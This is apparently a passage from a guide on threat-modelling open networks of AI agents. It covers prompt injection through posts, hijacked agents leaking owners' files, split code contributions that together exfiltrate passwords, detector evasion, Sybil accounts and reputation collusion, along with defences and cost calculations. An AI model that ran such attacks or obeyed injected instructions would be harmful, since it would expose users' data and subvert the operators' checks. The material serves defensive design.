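A defence is useful only if somebody can enforce it. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents and agree on common rules and infrastructure. An open environment has no central authority, and agents share standards only if their owners choose to adopt them.

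The example network falls between the federated and open tiers. Reid and colleagues class work on a shared open-source codebase as federated when contributors accept a common licence and contribution agreement and maintainers review what they submit. But they put customers who can't be relied on to follow the terms in the open tier. The example network has an operator and rules, but anyone can open an account and ignore the rules. The operator should probably assume federated-tier control over its site and only open-tier control over its participants.

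Accountability is one of the first things to weaken. A company can link each of its agents to a responsible employee, and federated partners can do much the same through a shared identity system. In the open tier, nobody has the authority to issue identities to everyone, so a banned agent can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook.

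Tracing a fault becomes harder too. Federated partners can agree to sign and share their logs, but a stranger can simply refuse.

Tests also lose some of their value in open networks. A company can assemble all its agents in an isolated environment and watch how they behave together. Federated partners can require one another to take part in joint tests. The operator of an open network can test an agent before admitting it, but the agent may behave differently afterwards. Although a test can reveal that an agent has a harmful ability, the agent may still have one that the test didn't find.

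Agreement between agents also becomes weaker evidence. A study of more than 350 language models, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company can reduce this problem by building its reviewing agents on different models, and federated partners can require one another to disclose which models they use. In the open tier, claims about which model an agent uses can rarely be checked, so ten matching reviews may represent far fewer than ten independent opinions.

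A company can stop an agent and everything that agent has started, but the example network's moderator can act only within the site. If the moderator closes an account, the agent behind it will keep running on its owner's computer with whatever it has already downloaded.

The operator can still use defences on its own site that work regardless of who sent a contribution. It can require a fixed format for submissions, limit their number, test them, delay publication and restrict what its own agents can do. It can also monitor the whole site for coordinated behaviour. Reid and colleagues consider such monitoring unavailable by default in open environments because no platform sits between the agents, but here the operator owns one. Monitoring the site will still miss anything that participants arrange elsewhere.

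### The example network's threat table

The staff need to define their ratings, or two people may mean different things by "high". A threat's likelihood is high if they expect it every week, medium if they expect it several times a year, and low if they expect it once a year or less. Its harm is high if nobody could fully undo the damage, medium if undoing it would take days of work, and low if the staff could undo it within an hour. The ratings describe the network before it has any defences.

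| At risk | Threat | Boundary | Likelihood / harm | Defence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and database | A malicious participant hides instructions in a post, and the summarising agent follows them | Discussion board to summarising agent | High / high | Remove the agent's password and let ordinary software save its digest | Engineer |
| Results and shared memory | A careless participant posts a result from a faulty script, and others build on it | Results board to shared memory | High / medium | Rerun the scoring program before accepting a result | Research lead |
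| Participants' files | A careless participant shares a script that deletes the folder it runs in | Code library to participants' computers | Medium / high | Run new code in an isolated environment before listing it | Engineer |
| Results | A deceptive participant reports a failed search that it never ran | Discussion board to shared memory | High / medium | Label the claim as untested and ask for logs | Research lead |
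| Private data | A hijacked honest agent posts its owner's files | Participant's agent to discussion board | Medium / high | Hold posts that appear to contain passwords or personal records | Moderator |
| Code library and good name | A malicious reviewer approves an accomplice's code, which contains a hidden way in | Review to code library | Low / high | Choose two reviewers at random and run security tests whatever they decide | Research lead |
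| Good name | A deceptive participant uses 200 accounts to vote its own work to the top | Registration to voting | Medium / medium | Rank work by test results instead of votes | Moderator |
| Reviewers' time | Irrelevant participants fill the review queue | Discussion board to review queue | High / low | Filter posts by topic and limit each account's volume | Moderator |

The reviewer in the sixth row is easy to miss because threat models usually list reviewers as a defence. On the example network, reviewers are outside participants, so a review can be deceptive or malicious like any other contribution.

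Careless contributions outnumber attacks by 26 to 1, so attacks do more damage overall only if the average attack does more than 26 times as much harm as the average careless contribution. Some attacks could easily do that much harm, such as one that exposed every participant's private data, but an operator shouldn't assume that they all do.

Five attacks a week are 260 a year. If the defences had a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, two or three would still succeed in an average year, and the chance of at least one success would be 93%. For high-harm threats, the staff should therefore limit what a successful attack can reach as well as trying to block it. For this reason, the first row takes away the agent's password instead of relying on a filter for suspicious posts.

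Huang and Habler (2025) use a similar format in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*. Each entry gives a weakness, the attacker's route, a risk rating and several defences. They rate malicious text in messages as high risk, and copying a company's model by questioning it repeatedly as medium risk because it is unlikely but could do serious harm. These ratings and the example network's are expert judgements, so an operator should revise them when it learns more from real contributions or from planted attackers.

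The last step is to record assumptions and gaps. In the example network, the assumption is that its three employees and its hosting company are honest. The network can't secure participants' own computers, and it has no defence against a participant who copies an unpublished idea and announces it elsewhere. Participants can use this record to decide what to share, and staff can use it to see which assumptions to revisit after an incident.

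*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) records two such gaps in the assistant's code: nothing detects unusual behaviour while the agent runs, and nobody tests its safety regularly. Other entries are less clear because they mix existing defences with recommendations. The entry on harmful add-ons, for example, lists an existing scanner alongside a recommendation that developers introduce signatures. A separate column showing each defence's status would keep readers from mistaking a recommendation for an existing defence.

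### How threat models go wrong

A long list of attacks doesn't show an operator what to fix first, and ratings may not either. Huang rates every threat to OpenClaw, but 21 of the 34 in the first six layers are critical or high, and a team of three can't start on 21 things at once. The team could choose between equally rated threats by how much work each defence takes. Removing the summarising agent's password might take the engineer an afternoon, while building an isolated environment for new code could take weeks, so the password should come first if the two threats have the same rating.

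Another common mistake is to assume that participants act alone. A table with one culprit per row can hide the combined threats that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn about. Suppose one account on the example network adds a harmless-looking function that collects system settings. A second account adds a function that sends text to a web address, and a third submits a script that uses both. A reviewer who checks each contribution separately may approve all three, although together they send passwords to a stranger. The week's five attacks could even be parts of a single attack. For every row, the staff should ask what the participant could do with a second account or an accomplice.

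Participants can also do harm together without planning to, as the agents in AI Village did. An operator that looked only for conspiracies would miss this harm.

Threat models also tend to leave out the operator's own agents and database, perhaps because the people writing them expect threats to come from outside. Reid and colleagues cite a disclosure that Moltbook allowed anyone to edit any post without logging in. An attacker could change a post after readers had checked it. None of the eight rows in the example network's table covers a change made after review. A ninth row could assign the engineer to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved contribution where changes to the main database can't affect it, and to block any version that doesn't match.

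The operator's defences can cause harm too. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of a security filter that rewrites a database request and drops part of its context, so the database returns wrong or sensitive records. If the example network put such a filter in front of its shared memory, a helpful participant could ask a legitimate question and receive somebody else's private data. The filter would need its own row in the table, with an owner who checks what it removes.

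## Deciding how suspicious to be

The example network's staff rated their threats by judgement. To decide how much checking is worth paying for, they also need to know how often contributions are bad, how much harm a bad one does and what a check costs. Researchers have tried to measure how often contributions are bad on Moltbook and got very different results.

### Harmful content on Moltbook

In *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs analysed 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model separated the benign posts from the rest, then sorted the rest into three kinds of harm. A post that fitted more than one kind went into the most serious one.

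| Class | What it covers | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 81.72% |
| Manipulative | Covert pressure, such as false authority or urgency | 12.88% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment and hate speech | 3.7% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of credentials and harmful commands | 1.48% |

The model judged the remaining 0.22% harmful but gave them no second label. Reviewers then read about 400 posts from all four classes. They disagreed with the model most often about manipulative posts, and 10a Labs warns that this class may be too broad. A security expert also reviewed the posts the model had labelled malicious. The 1.48% figure for malicious posts is therefore more reliable than the 18.28% figure for all harmful posts, although it could still leave out attacks that the model mistook for ordinary discussion.

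*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,312,238 Moltbook posts over 40 days, 10.0% of which were flagged as spam. The flag probably misses a lot of spam, because 64.1% of posts in the site's largest community were automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens. Those commands made up about 40% of all posts on the site.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also classified nearly 2.5 million posts and comments, using almost the same definitions as 10a Labs, and labelled 7.2% malicious, about five times the other estimate. They included comments and covered a longer period, but their method may also have raised the figure. Their classifier gave each item the label of the most similar group of examples, so a harmless post about tokens could have counted as malicious because it resembled a scam.

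*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) searched 39,026 posts for wording that could prompt a reader to act, and found it in 18.4% of them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) classed 28.7% of 137,485 posts as related to safety. The first count can include useful tutorials and the second can include warnings about scams, so neither figure is a rate of harm.

None of these figures measures the share of participants who are hostile, because a few accounts can produce many posts. In the 10a Labs data, two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 7,179 posts in a single day, including 4,999 in one minute. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious items to ten of 30,528 authors.

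The rates also depend on the site's rules. On 25 February, Moltbook began setting agents a maths puzzle before their posts became visible, and loosened its rules on following other agents. Over the next week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Daily posts also more than doubled, so the number flagged as spam each day grew almost fivefold. Because Moltbook made both rule changes at once, it is hard to separate their effects.

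A network with a defined task could have quite different rates. EinsteinArena publishes its scoring programs, so agents can test a solution on their own machines and, as Bianchi and colleagues put it, submit only when they have "a credible improvement". Many bad results should never reach the site. Moltbook's agents have no such test, and they post because a timer sends them to the site. But a defined task can also make some problems worse. A leaderboard gives participants a reason to exaggerate, and a library of code that others will run is an attractive place to hide an attack.

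The example network's staff should therefore measure their own rate of deliberately bad contributions by reading a random sample. If they read 200 contributions from one week and find four deliberately bad ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%. Attacks are even harder to count. If there were five attacks among the week's 1,000 contributions, a sample of 200 would contain none of them about a third of the time.

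### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the engineer installs a detector that catches 90% of deliberately bad contributions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a typical week, 20 of the 1,000 contributions are deliberately bad, counting both the false ones and the attacks, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980, so the moderator receives 67 flags, of which 18, or 27%, are right.

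A detector that catches 90% of bad contributions can still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag, because bad contributions are rare. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that the false-alarm rate is what limits systems that detect computer break-ins, and the same holds here. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contributions are bad and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the others. Even if it caught all 20, only 29% of its flags would be right. If it caught 18 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, 65% would be right.

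If the detector's errors are spread evenly, about 30 of the 49 wrongly flagged contributions are useful. An operator that blocked every flagged contribution would lose about 30 useful ones a week to stop 18 bad ones. The detector is still informative, because only two of the 933 unflagged contributions (0.2%) are bad, compared with 2% of all contributions.

Tests of real detectors show the same effect. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated what share of prompt-injection detectors' flags would be right as attacks became rarer. For the better of two detectors, 89.3% of flags would be right if one input in ten was an attack, 43.1% if it was one in 100, and 7.0% if it was one in 1,000. At the example network's rate of five attacks per 1,000, the same calculation gives about 27%.

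*PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, then a popular detector, at its standard setting. PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs. On the example network, it would catch about one attack and raise about 30 false alarms each week. Newer detectors may do better, but published results can overstate their performance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how many attacks detectors catch when they wrongly flag 1% of harmless material. The paper sets the detection threshold using the same harmless examples it tests on, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. The operator of a live network has to choose a threshold in advance.

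A low score can also mislead. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies real attacks that detectors rate as very unlikely to be attacks. Software that relies on the score will accept these attacks as safe. An attacker who can try many wordings against a public detector may find one that gets a low score. The 0.2% figure for unflagged contributions therefore holds only while attackers aren't adapting to the detector.

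### When to accept, reject or check

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. The operator can also check a flagged contribution before deciding.

Let B be the benefit of accepting a good contribution, L the loss from accepting a bad one, c the cost of a check and p the probability that a contribution is bad. The average value of each choice is:

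- accept: (1 − p)B − pL
- reject: 0, since the network neither gains nor loses
- check, then accept only if the contribution passes: (1 − p)B − c, if the check never makes a mistake

Suppose 2% of contributions are bad, a good contribution is worth 1, a bad one is worth −50, and an error-free check subtracts 0.2. On average, accepting a contribution unchecked is worth 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, rejecting it is worth 0, and checking it first is worth 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78. Accepting everything unchecked is therefore slightly worse than closing the network, even though 98% of contributions are good.

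Checking is better than accepting when pL > c, which here means p is above 0.4%. It is better than rejecting when (1 − p)B > c, which here means p is below 80%. The operator should check anywhere between those limits, so a rough estimate of p is enough. The two estimates of malicious content on Moltbook, 1.48% and 7.2%, would both lead to checking.

Without a check, the operator would need a much more precise estimate of p. Accepting is better than rejecting only when p is below B/(B + L), which is 1/51, or about 1.96%. The operator would therefore do better to accept at a rate of 1.9% and reject at 2.1%, but a sample of 200 contributions is too small to distinguish those rates.

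The detector's flags change p, and so the value of each choice:

| Contribution | Chance it is bad | Accept | Reject | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detector runs | 2% | −0.02 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Flagged | 27% | −12.70 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Not flagged | 0.2% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.80 |

On these figures, the best policy is to check the 67 flagged contributions and accept the other 933. This is worth 867 a week, compared with 780 for checking everything and 831 for rejecting whatever the detector flags and accepting the rest. But if attackers learned to avoid the detector and its catch rate fell from 90% to below about 81%, checking everything would be better.

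Making checks cheaper is a more reliable improvement than making labels more accurate, because it saves money on every check. If the engineer halved the cost of a check to 0.1, checking everything would be worth 880 a week, slightly more than the best policy with the detector, and the network wouldn't need a detector. A more accurate label helps only when it moves a contribution across one of the limits, from "check" to "accept" or "reject". For example, a flag that raises the chance of a bad contribution from 2% to 27% leaves the decision at "check".

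Real checks are imperfect. If a check misses 10% of bad contributions, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.1 per contribution, and the check's value falls from 0.78 to 0.68. That is still far better than accepting or rejecting everything. If running this check subtracted only 0.05 instead of 0.2, it would be worth 0.83, more than the perfect check's 0.78. An operator may therefore do better with a quick automatic test of everything than with an excellent inspection that it can seldom run.

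This changes when the possible loss is very large. If a bad contribution caused a loss of 500 instead of 50, the check that costs 0.2 and misses 10% of bad contributions would be worth −0.22, so rejecting the contribution would be better. The operator would need a more accurate check or a way to limit the damage the contribution could do.

The calculation so far also overvalues the other 980 contributions by treating each as worth 1. In the example network, only 600 are useful. If the 250 irrelevant ones are worth nothing and each of the 130 careless ones causes a loss of 5, then accepting everything is worth 600 − 1,000 − 650 = −1,050 a week. Checking everything perfectly is worth 600 − 200 = 400. A check that caught every deception and attack but no honest mistakes would be worth −250, which is worse than rejecting everything. A check should therefore test whether the work is sound, whatever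 the sender intended.

### What suspicion costs helpful participants

An operator can also try to make the agents themselves more suspicious. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, each with its own job. Once the agents had begun work, the researchers sent one of them a message meant to cause an explosion, often through other agents. They tested five language models under five conditions (no defence and four defences), and ran the simulation 36 times for each combination of model and condition.

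Two of the defences were instructions. One told agents to watch for suspicious messages, and the other also told them to warn their colleagues. The other two, which the researchers called "vaccines", were false memories of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. In one, the agent only refused the request, and in the other it also warned its colleagues. To test whether the defences made agents less willing to cooperate, the researchers gave them odd but harmless requests and counted how often they complied.

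| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Peigné and colleagues conclude that defences tend to reduce collaboration, but in these averages only the instructions reduced it. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, each instruction prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with one and 16.7% with the other. The false memory of refusing also prevented every explosion with that model, and acceptance stayed at 91.7%. Perhaps acceptance stayed high because the false memory gave the model a specific example of an attack, while the instructions gave only a general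 warning.

The instructions didn't make every model safer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of simulations without an explosion fell from 86.1% to 72.2% under one instruction and to 66.7% under the other.

All five models are now old, the experiment covered one kind of attack in one kind of workplace, and obeying odd requests is only a rough measure of collaboration. The sizes of these effects probably won't hold for current agents. Measuring collaboration as well as explosions is still worth copying, because an operator that counted only explosions would have thought the instructions nearly as good as the best vaccine and missed the drop in collaboration they caused.

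People can respond to suspicion by leaving. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia declined after peaking at 56,400 in March 2007. For each half-year between 2001 and 2011, raters who didn't know the dates judged from the first edits of 100 newcomers which of them were at least trying to help. The proportion of well-meaning newcomers stayed fairly steady from 2006 onwards. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these newcomers who saw another editor completely undo one of their first edits rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

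Halfaker and colleagues found that well-meaning newcomers had about 40% lower odds of staying if an editor had undone their work, after adjusting for the year and the number of first edits. The odds were lower still if the editor had used a tool designed for rapid rejection, although the size of that further drop is very uncertain.

Undone edits can't explain the whole decline. The share of newcomers who stayed fell by 14 percentage points, but it would have fallen by only about three if the extra 12% of newcomers whose edits were undone had all left for that reason. Deleted articles, automated warnings and a less friendly atmosphere may account for some of the rest. Editors who used Huggle, one of the rapid tools, replied to only 7% of newcomers who tried to discuss a rejected edit, while those who undid edits by hand replied to more than half.

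Halfaker and colleagues don't recommend giving up the tools, because without them volunteers would have much more work and quality would probably suffer. They suspect that part of the problem was limiting editors to "accept" or "reject", when they could have rewritten a flawed but useful edit. Rewriting would also suit many of the example network's 130 careless contributions.

These findings may not carry over to AI agents. An agent that visits a site on a timer will probably keep visiting after a rejection, unless its owner decides that the site is a waste of money. But if owners do withdraw their agents, rejecting a good contribution loses more than that contribution. Suppose one in ten wrongful rejections drives away a participant who would have made 20 more good contributions. Each wrongful rejection then loses another two good contributions on average. In the simpler calculation, where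 all 980 contributions are worth 1 each, the value of rejecting whatever the detector flags falls from 831 a week to 733, which is less than the 780 from checking everything.

### Assuming good faith while checking the work

Under Wikipedia's "assume good faith" guideline, editors should presume that other people are not trying to hurt the project, even when their actions are harmful. This seems to conflict with threat modelling, which starts with imagining what malicious participants could do.

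The guideline still allows checks. Editors don't have to keep presuming good faith when there is obvious evidence against it, such as vandalism, and penalties for repeated violations apply whatever the motive. On copyright, the guideline distinguishes between assuming that people intend to follow the rules and assuming that they have. An editor may believe that someone uploaded an image honestly and still delete it because its documentation is inadequate. In *Assume good faith/Archive 9*, a discussion of the guideline, an editor objects to people citing the guideline when someone merely asks for help verifying a source.

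Under the accept, reject or check rule, an operator can likewise believe that almost everyone means well and still check everything. If 2% of contributions are deliberately bad, an editor who presumes good faith is right 98% of the time, but checking is still worthwhile because the rare bad contribution does so much harm.

Wikipedia dealt with an AI agent this way in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an agent of that name wrote several new articles. Volunteers who review every new article recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the agent then disclosed what it was. An editor blocked it because the rules already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch, so nobody had to establish that the agent or its owner meant harm. In a later blog post, the agent called the block fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, so it objected more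 to their manner than to the check. The case doesn't show how many undisclosed agents went unnoticed.

Wikipedia generally publishes an edit first and reviews it afterwards, which is reasonable when another editor can undo the damage. This practice would be risky for a network of agents, because a prompt injection can make an agent send out its owner's passwords before anyone reviews the post, and removing the post won't undo the leak. The example network should check material before agents read it if the harm it could cause would be hard to reverse.

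The other difficulty is volume, because even if most participants mean well, one who doesn't may produce most of the contributions in a given hour, as in Moltbook's minute of 4,999 posts. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's stricter 2026 rules on AI-generated text, told Reporters' Lab that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor. Platforms can limit how much each participant contributes without accusing any of them of bad intent.

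Good faith is still a sound rule when writing to participants as a moderator. In the example network, 73% of the detector's flags fall on contributions that are not deliberately bad, so a message accusing the sender of deception or an attack would usually be wrong. A message saying that a script deleted files during a test, with the log attached, is accurate whether the sender was careless or malicious. Since feedback can also teach an attacker, a reasonable compromise is to explain which test the work failed but keep the detector's score and threshold private.

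## Admission, identity and reputation

An operator can try to keep bad contributions out by controlling who opens an account, and can use an account's record to decide how closely to check its work. Both methods assume that one account means one participant, which is often false in an open network.

### Five ways to admit a newcomer

The loosest admission rule is open registration, where a newcomer picks a name and starts posting. An operator can also ask for proof of work, a puzzle that takes computer time to solve, or for a deposit that it keeps if the participant misbehaves. It can require an invitation from an existing member who vouches for the newcomer. The strictest rule is to verify the identity of the agent's principal, the person or company responsible for it.

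| Rule | Whom it deters | What it costs helpful participants |
|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Nobody | Nothing at sign-up, but others have reason to distrust every newcomer |
| Proof of work | Spammers who open accounts in bulk on ordinary machines | Computing time, and more of it on a slow machine |
| Deposit | Spammers and repeat cheats, unless they are rich | Money they can't use meanwhile, and may lose through a wrong decision |
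| Invitation or voucher | Irrelevant and malicious strangers without contacts | Exclusion, if they are capable but know nobody |
| Verified principal | Deceptive and malicious participants who fear a lasting ban or a lawsuit | Privacy, and exclusion if they can't or won't identify themselves |

These rules do little about careless participants, who don't expect to cause harm but send most of the example network's harmful contributions. A hijacked agent also gets past every rule, because its membership and owner are genuine.

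Whether a deposit is fair depends on how fairly the moderator decides to keep it. Most of the detector's flags are false alarms, so the example network's moderator shouldn't keep a deposit on the basis of a flag alone.

### Why one participant can pass as many

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a machine, from the identities it presents to others. Without a central authority, a member who meets two identities can confirm that they belong to different entities only by setting a task that one entity could not do alone. Four short proofs show how little such tasks achieve:

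1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the network admits can pass the test under ρ names.
2. If the network tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can reuse the same machine for each test and open any number of accounts.
3. If q existing members can vouch a newcomer in, then q attackers can vouch for any number of false members. So can one attacker with enough resources to pass the test q times.
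4. If members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with minimal resources can show a different name to each group of q members. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, it can obtain 20 names.

Douceur concludes that a large network without a central authority can't prevent Sybil attacks in practice, because it would need participants with nearly equal resources and would have to test them all at once. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an early review of 90 papers, found no general solution, and most proposals tested resources despite these requirements.

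The example network's operator can supply the missing authority only if it links each account to a distinct person or company, or relies on somebody else who does. Running the sign-up page doesn't tell it which accounts share an owner. Douceur warns that operators can forget they are relying on an outsider. One storage system identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on the body that allocates addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for the internet would have undermined it.

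### The price of an account on EinsteinArena

Bianchi and colleagues describe a puzzle that every agent must solve to register on EinsteinArena. The server sends a random 32-byte challenge and a difficulty, k. The agent must find a value n for which SHA-256, applied to the challenge followed by n, gives an output that begins with k zero bits. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 unpredictable bits. The only known method is to try one n after another. Each try has a 1 in 2^k chance of success, so the search takes about 2^k tries on average, while the server computes SHA-256 only once to check the answer.

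If k is 20, opening an account takes about a million tries. At ten million tries a second, one processor core can open an account in a tenth of a second, the 200 accounts in the example network's voting threat in 21 seconds, and a million accounts in 29 hours.

Raising k by one doubles the work. At k = 30, the same core needs nearly two minutes to open one account and six hours to open 200. A graphics card that makes ten billion tries a second would open those 200 accounts in about 20 seconds. A harder puzzle slows everyone in the same proportion, so the graphics card can always open a thousand accounts in the time the core needs for one. Because agents register one at a time, an attacker can reuse the same machine for each account.

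EinsteinArena's registration puzzle discourages mass registration from cheap machines, as intended. It doesn't stop somebody who wants a few hundred accounts, and solving it doesn't show that an agent is honest or competent. The leaderboard can tolerate this because a program scores the solutions, so 200 copies of a bad solution score no higher than one. A site that ranked work by votes would need a stronger barrier.

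### Cheap names and the cost of distrust

Even a participant with one account at a time can cause trouble if it can replace that account for free. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model this as a game between randomly paired players who either cooperate or cheat. Each player gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 1. In each round, a fraction α of the players leave permanently and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

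If players can't change their names, they can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But if new names are free, a player can cheat and come back as a newcomer. The players can prevent this by requiring newcomers to cooperate with established players who may cheat them, so that a player who starts again loses as much as it gained by cheating. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave in each round. If a tenth leave, the average payoff is about 0.95.

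Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where a few players cheat by mistake or out of malice, no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers. This is less kind to newcomers than trusting them until they misbehave, but that alternative would let a cheat regain trust at any time by rejoining under a new identity.

An agent network could impose dues on newcomers by publishing their work more slowly, setting lower limits for them or checking them more closely. In the game, dues are fairly efficient because the established player gains from the newcomer's loss. But a delay alone benefits nobody, so an operator should prefer dues that produce something useful, such as an extra test of the newcomer's work.

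An entry fee also makes a fresh start expensive, but it is harder on poor participants. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones, and a tenth of the players leave in each round. Cheating once gains a rich player an extra payoff of 1, so a fee that deters it must be worth about 1 to a rich player, and therefore about 100 to a poor one. A poor player can expect to earn at most about 10 before leaving, so it would never join.

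One proposal is to give each participant a permanent pseudonym. A trusted intermediary checks who each person is and certifies only one name per person for each community. It uses blind signing to certify the name without learning it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. This would stop a banned participant from returning under a second certified name while letting honest participants stay anonymous. However, somebody still has to tell real people apart, an attacker could pay other people for their names, and a person who runs ten agents for good reasons would have only one name for all of them.

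### Moltbook's accounts and leaked tokens

In its first days, Moltbook had almost no barrier to registration, which helps explain how about 17,000 people had 1.5 million accounts. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, told Nolan (2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*) that he could register a million agents in minutes. The average was 88 accounts per person, but the typical owner may have had far fewer, since a single person could register so many.

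*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts, acting within a second of one another, produced 32% of all comments on Moltbook. After the site intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. Shared timing can therefore reveal accounts that probably have the same owner even when nothing at registration links them, although a careful attacker could add random delays.

Moltbook also failed to protect its accounts. Anyone who found a key in the website's code could read and change almost the whole database, including about 1.5 million tokens. A token is a secret string that a program sends with each request, and the site treats whoever sends it as the account's owner. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) explains that a thief could use one to edit or delete an agent's posts, or to post malicious instructions in its name. Theft from an agent with a good record would have been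 worse, because readers would have trusted the thief. According to Li, the site shut down for about 44 hours and reset every token, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Moltbook later patched the database.

EinsteinArena also gives its agents tokens. An operator can limit the damage from a leak by storing only a cryptographic hash of each token, which is useless to a thief who copies the database. Storing hashes wouldn't have been enough on Moltbook, where an intruder could also have replaced a stored hash with the hash of a token it had made up.

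### What a signed agent card proves

The owner of a signed agent card keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, so no website has to store the secret. In the process Ghumare describes, software first puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with the private key. A reader's software fetches the public key and checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the content.

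Signing an agent card stops an attacker from taking a trusted company's card and changing only the address where other agents send work. But the attacker can still write a similar card and sign it with their own key. That signature is valid, so whoever reads the card needs to know beforehand which key belongs to the company, and A2A has no standard registry for looking it up.

A signature also does not show that the agent has the skills on its card, that its owner is honest, or that the card's text is safe for another agent to read. One person can make 200 keys in moments and sign 200 cards. But valid signatures from the same key do show that someone holding that key signed each card, so a network can attach a record to the key. As with any other name, the record will restrain its holder only if starting again with a new key puts the holder at some disadvantage.

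### From a simple score to EigenTrust

The simplest reputation score subtracts the number of bad outcomes from the number of good ones. An account with 30 sound contributions and 2 faulty ones scores 28, but so does an account with 100 sound and 72 faulty ones. If members supply the ratings, an attacker can also open extra accounts to rate its main one highly.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give more weight to ratings from members who are themselves trusted. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off fake or damaged files as real ones. It has four steps:

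1. Each member subtracts its bad experiences with every other member from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. It divides each of these scores by their total, so that every member has exactly one unit of trust to share out. Nobody gains influence by awarding enormous scores.
3. The algorithm adds up the trust that each member receives, weighting every rating by the rater's own score. It repeats this until the scores stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.
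4. In every round, a fixed share of everyone's trust, a, goes to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers.

Member i's score is tᵢ = (1 − a) Σⱼ cⱼᵢ tⱼ + a pᵢ, where cⱼᵢ is the share of member j's trust that goes to i, and pᵢ is member i's share of the trust reserved for pre-trusted members.

The fourth step defends against mutual praise. Suppose a network has a pre-trusted founder and an honest member who trust only each other, and two cheats who trust only each other. If a is 0.2, the cheats lose a fifth of their trust in each round and get none back, so their scores shrink towards zero. But if one cheat does the honest member a favour and gains a tenth of that member's trust, the pair ends up with 15% of all the trust in the network. If that cheat had given its own trust to the founder instead of its partner, it would have had only 3%.

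In one of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations of file sharing, 40% of the members supplied only fake files and praised one another. About 87% of downloads were fake without the EigenTrust reputation system, and about 10% with it. The remaining fakes came mostly from honest members who sometimes passed on bad files by mistake. In a network of 53 good members and 20 malicious ones, the malicious members did the most damage when they supplied genuine files half the time, which made 28% of downloads fake.

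The cheats did even better when they divided the work. Some supplied only genuine files and used the reputation they earned to recommend others who supplied only fakes. The group could then cause 5,000 fake downloads while providing 400 genuine ones, compared with more than 1,000 when they didn't divide the work.

Marcianò's method in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures* looks for mutual praise directly, flagging two agents if they give each other high and similar ratings while the other agents rate them poorly. The last condition avoids flagging good collaborators, who may also praise each other. In an invented example with 12 agents, the method identifies two colluding pairs and clears three popular agents who rate one another highly. But it compares agents two at a time, so it could miss a ring in which A praises B, B praises C and C praises A, which is the kind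 of ring the cheats used in Kamvar and colleagues' study.

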